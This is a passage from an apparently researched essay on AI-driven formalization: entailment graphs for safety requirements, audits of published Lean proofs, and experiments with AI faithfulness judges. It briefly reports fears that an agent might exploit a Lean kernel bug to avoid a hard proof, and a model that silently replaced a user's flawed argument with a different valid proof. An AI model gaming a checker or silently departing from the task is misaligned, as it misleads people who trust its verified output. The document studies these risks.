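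A translator could also avoid errors by declining to translate the textbook passage until it had found a proof that n_e exists. But it could not eventually recognise every passage in which n_e exists, because that would make the existence of n_e a first-level question, like halting, and the theorem places it on the second level. A translator that never errs will therefore decline some meaningful passages however long it runs.

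Much of the ambiguity in requirements concerns what people intend, which computation alone cannot determine. Even the ability to solve the halting problem would not reveal whether an administrator expects a broken forbid policy in Cedar to block access. In such cases, a translator can settle for an inexact formula and make sure it errs in a harmless direction.

### Formulas that need to be right in one direction

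Whether it is harmless for a formula to be too strict or too loose depends on how people will use it. Suppose a company rejects every configuration that fails the formula. Acar and Goldweber point out that the formula then has to be sufficient, meaning that any configuration that satisfies it also meets the intended requirement. If the formula is stricter than the requirement, the company will reject some acceptable configurations, but it won't accept any that violate the requirement.

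A customer who relies on a formula assumes it is true of a system that somebody else built to meet the requirement. The formula therefore has to be necessary, meaning that the requirement implies it. If the formula is weaker than the requirement, the customer assumes less than they safely could, but nothing false.

So a formula that is stronger than the requirement is safe to enforce but unsafe to assume. If the formula is too weak, it can safely be assumed, but enforcing it doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem was too strong, so it was harmless as a goal to prove but unsafe as an assumption.

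### An entailment graph for a payment service

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." They suppose that a language model, asked to formalize this, produces four candidates:

- **TLS_JWT**: every request uses mutual TLS, a protocol in which client and server both present certificates, and also carries a JSON Web Token (JWT), here a signed token that authorizes payments.
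- **TLS_IP**: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved IP address.
- **TLS**: every request uses mutual TLS.
- **CRED**: every request has some valid credential, such as an API key, a token or a certificate.

With P(r) for "r is a request to the payment service", the formulas are:

```
TLS      =  ∀r: P(r) → mtls(r)
CRED     =  ∀r: P(r) → cred(r)
TLS_JWT  =  TLS ∧ (∀r: P(r) → jwt(r))
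TLS_IP   =  TLS ∧ (∀r: P(r) → ipok(r))
```

The next step is to order them by strength. One formula entails another if the other is true in every situation in which the first is true. A solver, a program that checks entailments automatically, compares the candidates in pairs. It merges any that are equivalent and draws an arrow from each stronger formula to each weaker one that it entails. The result is the entailment graph:

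```
TLS_JWT ──→ TLS ──→ CRED
TLS_IP  ──→ TLS
```

The full graph also has direct arrows for the longer routes, such as TLS_JWT to CRED. Acar and Goldweber add the formula False at the strong end, since it entails everything, and True at the weak end. The arrow from TLS to CRED depends on more than logic, because somebody has to supply the fact that a certificate counts as a valid credential.

Suppose that an arrow runs from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v. Two formulas describe the difference between them:

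```
co-residual:   v ∧ ¬u    what v allows and u forbids
residual:      v → u     what must be added to v to get u back
```

For the arrow from TLS_JWT to TLS, the co-residual describes services where every request uses mutual TLS but at least one lacks a payment token. The residual is the condition that if every request uses mutual TLS, every request also carries a payment token.

To find a formula to enforce, a downward search starts at the strong end and tries to move to weaker formulas. At each arrow it puts one question to a language model: in this context, do the cases in the co-residual also meet the requirement? If the model accepts, the search moves on to v. The question is enough because anything v allows is either in the co-residual or allowed by u, and the search reached u only after establishing that u is sufficient. With s for the requirement, c for the context and ⊨ for "entails",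 Acar and Goldweber prove:

```
if  u ∧ c ⊨ s,   then   v ∧ c ⊨ s   exactly when   (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ c ⊨ s
```

The search stops when it cannot weaken any formula further. The formulas it has reached are the sufficient frontier, meaning the weakest candidates that guarantee the requirement.

An upward search looks for a formula to rely on. It starts at the weak end and asks at each arrow whether the requirement guarantees the residual:

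```
if  s ∧ c ⊨ v,   then   s ∧ c ⊨ u   exactly when   s ∧ c ⊨ (v → u)
```

It stops at the necessary frontier, the strongest candidates that the requirement guarantees.

A configuration that meets any formula on the sufficient frontier satisfies the requirement, and one that fails any formula on the necessary frontier violates it. The candidates leave all other configurations undecided, and the ambiguity residue is a formula that describes exactly those:

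```
residue  =  (all of the necessary frontier)  ∧  ¬(any of the sufficient frontier)  ∧  c
```

If no configuration satisfies the residue, the context has settled what the requirement means.

The downward search needs classical logic because it assumes that u is either true or false in every situation. Acar and Goldweber give a small counterexample in constructive logic, where the search accepts a formula that is too weak. This matters when applying the method to statements in a proof assistant built on constructive logic.

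### How the context changes the answer

First suppose the service handles card payments on an open network. It must follow PCI-DSS, the card industry's security standard, which in this example requires proof of authorization for payments specifically. No list of approved addresses covers all legitimate clients, so TLS_IP contradicts the context. The solver can detect the contradiction, so the search skips TLS_IP. The downward search then tries to drop the token from TLS_JWT, but the language model rejects the step because of the standard. The upward search goes from CRED through TLS to TLS_JWT. Both searches end at the same formula, so the residue is empty.

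In a regulated environment that requires at least two independent layers of authentication, TLS_JWT and TLS_IP are both sufficient, and neither can be weakened to TLS alone. The upward search stops at TLS because the requirement does not specify which second layer to use. The residue is TLS ∧ ¬JWT ∧ ¬IP, where JWT and IP stand for the token and address conditions. It describes services where every request uses mutual TLS, some request lacks a payment token, and some request, possibly a different one, comes from an address that is not on the list. This suggests asking whoever wrote the requirement whether the second layer has to be one of these two or can be any independent layer.

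For a trusted internal network with no compliance rules, Acar and Goldweber add a fifth candidate, COND, under which only requests that arrive need credentials. The downward search reaches CRED, since any credential will do here, but the model rejects the step to COND. The upward search starts at COND and cannot reach CRED. The residue, COND ∧ ¬CRED, includes a newly deployed service that has no credential checks and has not yet been connected to the network. This service satisfies COND only because it has received no requests, much as the system with no test hours passed its failure limit.

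| Context | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | TLS_JWT | TLS_JWT | Nothing |
| At least two independent layers | TLS_JWT or TLS_IP | TLS | Whether a different second layer would do |
| Trusted internal network | CRED | COND | Whether a service without traffic needs credential checks |

The residue also depends on the candidates. Without COND, the upward search on the internal network could not leave True. The residue would then include every service that fails CRED, even one that lets in requests without credentials. Acar and Goldweber prove that adding candidates can only shrink the residue or leave it unchanged.

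### What the theorem assumes

The requirement and the context are in English, so a language model has to judge whether each entailment holds. A solver could do this if both were already formulas. Acar and Goldweber call the model a sound judge if every entailment it accepts holds for the intended requirement and context. Their main theorem is that, with a sound judge, every formula on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce and every formula on the necessary frontier is safe to rely on.

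The theorem holds even if the candidates are poor. If they all are, the search returns a very strict formula or reports that none is sufficient. The theorem also allows the judge to reject entailments that hold. Doing so only stops a search early, leaving a stricter formula to enforce or a weaker one to rely on. The search is guaranteed to find the weakest sufficient candidates and the strongest necessary ones only if the judge is also complete, meaning it accepts every entailment that holds.

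This is compatible with the limit Bastounis and colleagues proved, because the judge can reject whenever it is uncertain. A judge that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

Acar and Goldweber used Lean to check their proofs that, if the judge is sound, the selected formulas are safe. If the judge's answers are correct for a reading of the requirement other than the intended one, the guarantee applies to that reading.

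The example with two independent layers shows how easily the condition can fail. To climb from CRED to TLS, the judge had to accept that the requirement guarantees mutual TLS. But a service that demands a payment token and an approved address has two arguably independent layers and doesn't use mutual TLS. If such a service meets the requirement, TLS is not necessary, and a customer who relies on it is assuming something false.

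### The trial on AWS properties

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety properties of cloud configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidate formulas for each property and also served as the judge, with five votes on every question. An AI agent had described the context using technical documentation. For 44 of the properties, all ten candidates were equivalent, so any way of selecting one gave the same result. An expert assessed the selections for the other 20. To find out what each property allowed, Acar and Goldweber deployed both conforming and violating configurations on AWS.

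One property required all methods in a stage (a published version of an API) to have logging enabled. Of the ten candidates, four required logging on every method but accepted a stage with no methods configured. Three also required the stage to have at least one method, and the other three fell into two smaller groups. A majority vote would choose the group of four. On AWS, however, a stage without logging is a violation, so the stricter formula was correct, and the downward search selected it. The residue was "the stage has no methods".

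The two baselines were majority vote and Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model is given all the candidates at once and picks the most consistent one. Acar and Goldweber also ran their own method without the graph. In that version, the same model judged separately whether each candidate guaranteed the requirement, and the program chose the weakest candidate that passed.

| Method, on 20 properties | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No selection |
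|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same judge without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative comparison because it used the same judge. Without the graph, the judge contradicted itself on three properties, accepting a weaker formula and rejecting a stronger one that implied it. Judging the difference between two formulas seems to be easier for the model than comparing a whole formula with an English sentence.

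Twenty cases are too few to establish a low failure rate. A method that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12 percent of the time. The graph's advantage over majority vote is probably real, since if the two methods were equally good, all five of their disagreements about safety would favour the graph only one time in 32. The evidence for an advantage over Universal Self-Consistency is weaker, because there were only two such disagreements, and both would favour the graph one time in four if the methods were equally good.

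Both authors did this work at AWS, on AWS's own properties, and Acar is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. They had an interest in the method's success and knew the domain well. Cloud configurations also have published schemas that list the permitted fields and values, and most safety requirements for AI systems have nothing like them. In the method's favour, deploying the configurations tested meaning without relying on anyone's opinion, and the paper reports its failures in detail.

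The 44 properties on which all candidates agreed deserve more suspicion than they got. The program treats the strongest candidates as sufficient without consulting the judge. If all ten candidates are equivalent, there are no arrows between them, so the judge gets no questions. If the model made the same unstated choice in all ten, that choice would enter the specification without the judge reviewing it.

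### Where the judge went wrong

For a larger trial, Acar and Goldweber made two altered versions of each property, which gave 192 statements. They asked the model for ten *distinct* formalizations of each, without describing the context. For 152 of the statements, the model produced valid candidates that were not all equivalent. Majority vote chose a formula weaker than what the judge had certified on 23.7 percent of these, and Universal Self-Consistency did so on 22.4 percent. The graph method scores perfectly on this measure because its own judge sets the standard. Joining all ten candidates with "and" would also score 152 out of 152, since the measure doesn't penalise formulas for being too strict.

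To look for actual errors, Acar and Goldweber had Claude Opus 4.6 review the graph method's selections, then inspected the 13 it flagged. In ten cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. The method should have reported this, but it had not checked its starting points and returned a formula that was too weak. In the other three, the judge had accepted a false entailment. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as cases where the method should have abstained, so they report that it was safe on at least 149 of 152 statements. If we count the formulas it actually returned, it was safe on 139.

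The three confirmed errors are a lower bound on the number of unsafe selections, because nobody inspected the selections that the reviewer didn't flag. The reviewer was also the model that wrote and judged the formulas, so it could easily have missed an error that came from its own misreading.

Two of the three errors concerned a property that requires a setting for encryption in transit to be "ENABLED". The selected formula also allowed "enabled" in lower case, because the judge had reasoned that the statement didn't specify capitalisation. AWS recognises only the upper-case value, so a configuration could pass the check and still send data unencrypted. The third error concerned a rule about inline code that ended with the words "(Node.js and Python only)". Inline code works only in those two languages, but the judge read the words as limiting the rule to them, so the formula accepted Java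 configurations that cannot be deployed. Acar and Goldweber call this reading textually defensible. In all three cases, the model settled a detail that the sentence had left open.

They also measured the judge's soundness directly on the original 20 properties, using the expert's formula as the meaning of each statement. Of the 30 entailments the judge had accepted, 22 held, one was false, and the solver could not decide the other seven because they depended on facts stated only in English. In the false one, the judge had checked cloud functions one at a time and missed a configuration in which a second function broke the rule. This error did not affect the final selection. The judge's five votes were unanimous on 86 percent of all questions, but this shows only consistency, because a model can misread a sentence the same way five times.

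An error rate of one in 23 may be tolerable when searches are short, as in this trial, where the downward searches took about one accepted step per property. If a search through a larger specification took ten steps and errors were independent, the chance that every step was right would be only about 64 percent.

An unsound judge also makes the ambiguity residue unreliable. Suppose the judge had wrongly allowed the step from CRED to COND on the internal network. The downward search would have ended at COND, where the upward search also ends, so the residue would have been empty. The company would then enforce a rule that a disconnected service satisfies without checking any credentials, and the method would classify the requirement as unambiguous.

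## What audits of published formal mathematics found

Readers can check a formal translation by comparing it with the original text, and in autumn 2026 mathematicians had much to compare. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations on 8 September and published a Lean version with it. OpenAI released 722 more papers on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Readers who compared such code with the accompanying text mostly found places where the text claims more than the code proves, or something different.

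### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November Buzzard published four questions on Xena that people should ask before they call a theorem correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on an AI-written website, reprints them:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

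Computers can do most of the checking for questions 2 to 4, though they may need to be large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Question 4 became pressing after the kernel bug of July 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people feared an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. He has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked. He responded by writing con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

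Answering question 1 requires somebody who understands both texts. Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages against the four questions, and six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but the site's AI agents could repair them without changing any statement. The agents also compared the files with the English descriptions of them and found thirteen sentences that were stronger than what the files prove. They listed twenty further problems for later. In most of those, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page describes the real thing that the definition stands for. Cedar's theorem about a Lean model of its authorizer has the same limit.

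AI agents wrote these pages and also audited them, so the audit may have missed misreadings that the writer and the auditor share.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Many readers faced question 1 at once after the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. He objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could study the solutions. He says that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority.

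Buzzard is more optimistic about Lean, but he warns that the main theorem of a paper with Lean code may not be machine-checked. For around 38 of the results with code, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI said only that each paper came with some Lean code. In some cases, that code covers intermediate results. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

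Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on the rings' dimension or characteristic. The conjecture concerns the multiplicity of a local ring, a whole number that measures how irregular a geometric object is near a point. It predicts that the multiplicity cannot go down when a ring is replaced by a larger ring of a certain well-behaved kind. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, although Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement already.

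OpenAI keeps this Lean file in a folder named after Comparator, the tool that accepted Karazoupis's misleading Goldbach statement. Comparator checks that a proof establishes the statement in a "challenge" file. If the challenge file contains Corollary 5.4, the code can pass questions 2, 3 and 4 without establishing whether Lech's conjecture is true. Someone has to read the file to see which theorem it contains. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

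Buzzard's post gives two inconsistent figures for the amount of code. It first says that around 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but later refers to 290 theorems with code. The second figure may count only theorems and not every paper with any Lean code, but the post doesn't explain the difference. The 38 cases are 12 percent of 325 or 13 percent of 290.

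Neither percentage is the share of bad translations. The main theorem is missing in the 38 cases, which is about the easiest mismatch to notice. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet answered his four questions for many of the other papers, although he has no reason to expect bad answers. OpenAI has retracted three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

The missing theorems reflect an unusual kind of silent choice, in which someone or something decided which part of each paper to formalize and formalized that part correctly. Readers go wrong when they assume that Lean checked the whole paper because the paper comes with Lean code. A company could make the same mistake about its safety requirements if it has a collection of proofs but no list of which proof belongs to which requirement.

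### How much a reader has to check

Even when a file contains the right theorem, a reader may need to study a lot of code to understand what the theorem means. The amount of code has little to do with the length of the proof.

The statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures is more than 10,000 lines long because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. For example, it does not define the cycle class map, which connects the algebraic side of the conjecture with the topological side.

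Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a theorem that lists them: some infinite families, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof in 2026. The theorem's statement takes up five lines, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions the statement depends on. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so those definitions are Tau Ceti's own. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

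He considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If Tau Ceti's definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence that the statement is not too strong, but much weaker evidence that it is not too weak. If the definition of an entry on the list is too loose and accidentally covers extra groups, every finite simple group is still on the list, and the theorem is still provable. In an extreme case, an entry that covered all finite simple groups would make the theorem trivial.

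The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the shortest of the three and by far the best checked. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib already defined the function and stated the hypothesis, so a reader had no new definitions to study, even though the proof ran to 17 million lines. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof.

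The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. For question 1, it relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. For question 3, volunteers wrote a small file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

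A comparison like this could still go wrong if the prover's copy of Mathlib differed from the official one, because a changed definition of the zeta function would alter a statement's meaning without altering its wording. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for this by comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. He also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

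Alpöge's release also proves versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that these statements were written for the release, so nobody had vetted them in advance. Two of them need a strict inequality to exclude zeros with real part exactly 0, which some L-functions have. With `≤` in place of `<`, they would include those zeros and be false. A reader could easily miss that one-character difference, but here, too, a failed proof would have exposed the error.

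Alpöge had the advantage of a specification that other people had written and reviewed before he started. Someone translating a new safety requirement usually has no such text, so their position is closer to that of whoever defined the sporadic groups.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

A paper and its Lean code can also state the same main theorem but prove it differently. Bastounis and colleagues begin with a small example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the argument that the user submitted.

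If an English argument contains an error, an AI system must depart from the argument to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. The paper proves that a solution of these equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time. One of its lemmas concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. An operator N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction, v = (√2 − 1, 1), and N⁻¹ undoes this. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m can be:

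```
paper:   size of N⁻¹F up to order m   ≤   C · size of F up to order m + 4
Lean:    size of N⁻¹F up to order m   ≤   K · size of F up to order m + 5
```

The paper's number 4 comes from a short calculation:

1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). To undo N, divide each wave by a multiple of v·k. This number can be close to zero, but never so close that the division enlarges the wave by more than a constant times 1 + |k|.
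2. Taking m derivatives of a wave enlarges it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴ to begin with.
4. Together these give 1/(1 + |k|)³ for each wave. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin grows like r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

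With only three extra derivatives, the total would grow without limit, like the sum of 1/r. The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it reuses an auxiliary theorem that sums fourth powers where the paper sums third powers. Its estimate is therefore weaker, since it requires stronger assumptions about F.

This caused no problem for the Lean proof, since F is smooth and all its derivatives are bounded. The paper's calculation also looks sound, but it is the only support for the paper's estimate with four derivatives, which the Lean code does not confirm.

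The other mismatch is larger. It occurs in a proof that a certain fluid problem has only one solution. The paper takes two solutions, calls the difference of their velocities w and the difference of their pressures π, and sets out to show that w is zero. On the way it bounds the effect of π near the edge of a large ball of radius R. With B for the size of w in that region, A for how steeply w varies there, and C for a constant that does not depend on R, the two bounds are:

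```
paper:   (C/R) · [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2)  +  R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:    C · [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²)  +  R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms agree, because 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The rest differs, and A appears only in the Lean version. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but recovering the paper's bound would require a limit on A in terms of B. If w is zero, A and B are too, so the paper's bound is 0 while the Lean bound is C/R². But the Lean bound holds at every moment, and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

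The proofs also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that connect pressure with velocity. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators and compensates with an inequality that involves how steeply w varies, which is where A comes from. This may have been easier than formalizing the cited theorem.

Human formalizers make such substitutions too. Lee recalls that his project on sphere packing replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument, and he told readers about the change. He regards this as one of the benefits of formalizing, since it can lead to a better proof.

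Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claims about whether OpenAI's English proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, likewise lists a Navier–Stokes blow-up theorem among formalized results. Bastounis and colleagues object that readers may trust the paper's lemmas because of the Lean code, and they want the paper to go through ordinary peer review.

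Whether the mismatched lemmas count as mistranslations depends on what OpenAI promised. Its repository describes the code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. The lemmas contradict this description if "results" means every numbered estimate, but not if it means only the main theorems. Nobody had stated the criterion by which the two texts should be equivalent, which Mensfelt and colleagues call E.

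Engineers could have the same trouble with a document that explains a machine-checked safety proof. Suppose the document says that a vehicle avoids collisions if its sensors give four seconds' warning, but the lemma in the formal proof requires five. The current sensors give six, so the theorem about the vehicle holds. If somebody later relies on the document and fits cheaper sensors that give four and a half seconds, the machine-checked proof will no longer cover the vehicle.

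### Twenty-six textbooks

When the aim is to translate a whole book, the definitions and intermediate statements are part of the product. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) presented AutoformBot, a system in which thousands of AI agents translate textbooks into Lean. The team, mostly at Meta, applied it to 26 open-access textbooks. Meta's summary, *AutoformBot* (2026), describes the result as "a verified library" of over 45,000 Lean declarations.

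Lean users soon examined parts of it on their discussion forum, and Bastounis and colleagues quote three of them. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which, according to the paper, the system had formalized 56 percent of the target statements. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error, and wrote: "The reality is that 0% of the statements here are accurately formalized." Brian Nugent looked at the folder on algebraic geometry. According to the project's website, the system had proved about 60 percent of the book, but Nugent thought the proved results appeared to be exactly those already in Mathlib. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in algebraic geometry.

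McCarthy and Nugent describe different problems. Statements with fatal errors are unfaithful, whereas a statement that repeats a Mathlib theorem may be faithful. But when a statement repeats a theorem, the system has added little, and its score reflects how much of the book human formalizers had already covered.

The project's agents looked for unfaithful statements and for cheating, but Bastounis and colleagues note that other AI systems did most of this checking. In slides from June, Meta (2026) lists using language models to judge faithfulness as one of the project's limitations, and plans to work with Lean experts on the problem. If McCarthy is right, the judges passed more than half of one book's statements when they should have passed none. That would be a much worse result than Acar and Goldweber's judge achieved on cloud configurations, where each statement was a single sentence and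 the model did not have to build a whole theory's definitions first.

These were comments in an online discussion, and McCarthy's and Nugent's cover only one or two of the 26 books. Both commenters had reason to pick subjects they knew, and algebraic geometry may be harder to translate than combinatorics because of its long chains of definitions. The comments still show that "verified" meant only that Lean had accepted the code.

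After OpenAI's release, some people called for AI systems to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) replied that a badly done effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Later results build on a library's definitions, so an error in one definition can change the meaning of theorems that seem unrelated to it.

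### Why these cases do not add up to an error rate

A single lemma whose Lean version differs from the original is enough to show that Lean did not check everything in the Navier–Stokes paper. But the audits so far can't be used to estimate how often translations go wrong, because the auditors chose cases where they expected trouble. Bastounis and colleagues chose two estimates from a paper of well over a hundred pages. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies and told it in the prompt that they were concerned about the translation. They checked the two mismatches by hand, so these are real, but nobody knows how many lemmas match. After a preliminary look, they also predict that OpenAI's formal proof about the related Euler equations contains substantial mistranslations.

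The audits also count different things as errors, so averaging their results would be meaningless. Buzzard's 38 cases involve no false claim by OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes mismatches leave the main theorem intact, and McCarthy's fatal errors make a statement worthless. And auditors find obvious gaps, such as a missing theorem, before they find errors hidden in the definitions.

A better audit would start from a complete list. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes a library of mathematical finance in which Coelho tracks 330 results and puts each into one of four classes:

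| Class | What the Lean code contains |
|---|---|
| Full formalization | The intended claim |
| Thin wrapper | A theorem that a library already had, under a new name |
| Reduced statement | A core of the claim, with additional assumptions |
| Placeholder | No real formalization yet |

The classes would have distinguished Nugent's complaint from McCarthy's, and such a list could have shown readers of OpenAI's paper 194 that the code covers only a corollary. The grades in Coelho's project are self-assigned, so someone else would have to test them.

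Independent readers could do that on a random sample. If they read 60 randomly chosen statements and found every one faithful, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the statements are wrong. If 5 percent were wrong, a random sample of 60 would be free of errors less than one time in twenty. This assumes the readers notice every error. If they notice only half, the same result rules out only error rates above about 10 percent.

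## Controlled experiments on how AI systems formalize

In an experiment, researchers can choose a list of statements in advance, have an AI system translate all of them, and judge every output to get an error rate for that list. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 graduate-level statements from open textbooks. In the June version, 89.5 percent of the AI agent's translations compiled in Lean, but AI judges accepted only 60.5 percent as faithful. The October revision cut the list to 227 statements and found almost the same gap, with 87.2 percent compiling and 57.7 percent accepted as faithful.

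### Statements that compile but mean something else

The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had to write only Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. It could request a draft from Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, look up names in Mathlib or on the web, and compile its file to read Lean's error messages. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, compared each compiling statement with the English original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful only if both judges gave it at least 9.

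GPT-5.2 was therefore grading an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could let shared misreadings through. People tested the rule in three audits:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 of the agent's translations that both judges had accepted | 67 faithful |
| Three reviewers, by majority | All 67 that compiled but failed the consensus rule | 54 unfaithful, 13 faithful |
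| Three reviewers, by majority | 59 translations of randomly chosen statements by another system, Aristotle | Agreed with the rule on 54 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate from these audits that about 30 percent of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful. The human verdicts are also somewhat unreliable. Two of the three reviewers who read the rejected translations co-wrote the paper. The reviewers also disagreed, with one judging 22 of 67 faithful and another 8 of 62. In the Aristotle sample, both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a translation about series, but a later check in Lean showed that it assumed absolute convergence, which the textbook did not.

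One of the agent's rejected translations went wrong because of a Mathlib default. The textbook says that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation a 6, Gemini gave it a 10, and the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

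In another case, the agent dropped the connection between two variables. According to the textbook, a complex function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and sends every loop γ in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The agent wrote, in effect, "for every loop γ there is a loop γ₀ that can shrink to a point", without requiring γ₀ to be the image of γ under g. This condition holds for any g, because γ₀ can stay at one point. The resulting theorem is false because, for example, g(z) = z on the plane without zero is never zero but has no logarithm.

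Both of these statements are false, so a failed proof would expose them, whereas the extra assumption about series only makes its theorem weaker.

To find out where the errors came from, Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with different combinations of tools on the same 227 statements:

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Compiler messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
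| Compiler messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Compiler messages, search and Herald's drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Compiler messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but they also made compiling a weaker sign of faithfulness. Without tools, 83 percent of the compiling translations were acceptable, compared with 63 percent when the agent could read the messages. The rate probably fell partly because harder statements now compiled. But the software also ended a run as soon as Lean reported success, and nothing enforced the prompt's instruction to check the meaning before finishing.

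### When the translator is better than the judge

In October, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without tools, the models produced translations that compiled 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent of the statements from each model and rejected 54 translations that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these 54 and classified only 4 as translation errors. They classified 32 as judge errors, 11 as defects in the English statements, and 7 as a mixture of judge error and defects in the English.

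Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work here, and the same review procedure missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. But some of the evidence does not depend on any reviewer. Lean proved the two models' translations equivalent in nine cases where GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula from medical testing. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then:

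```
share of rejections that are real errors  =  e(1 − m) / ( e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f )
```

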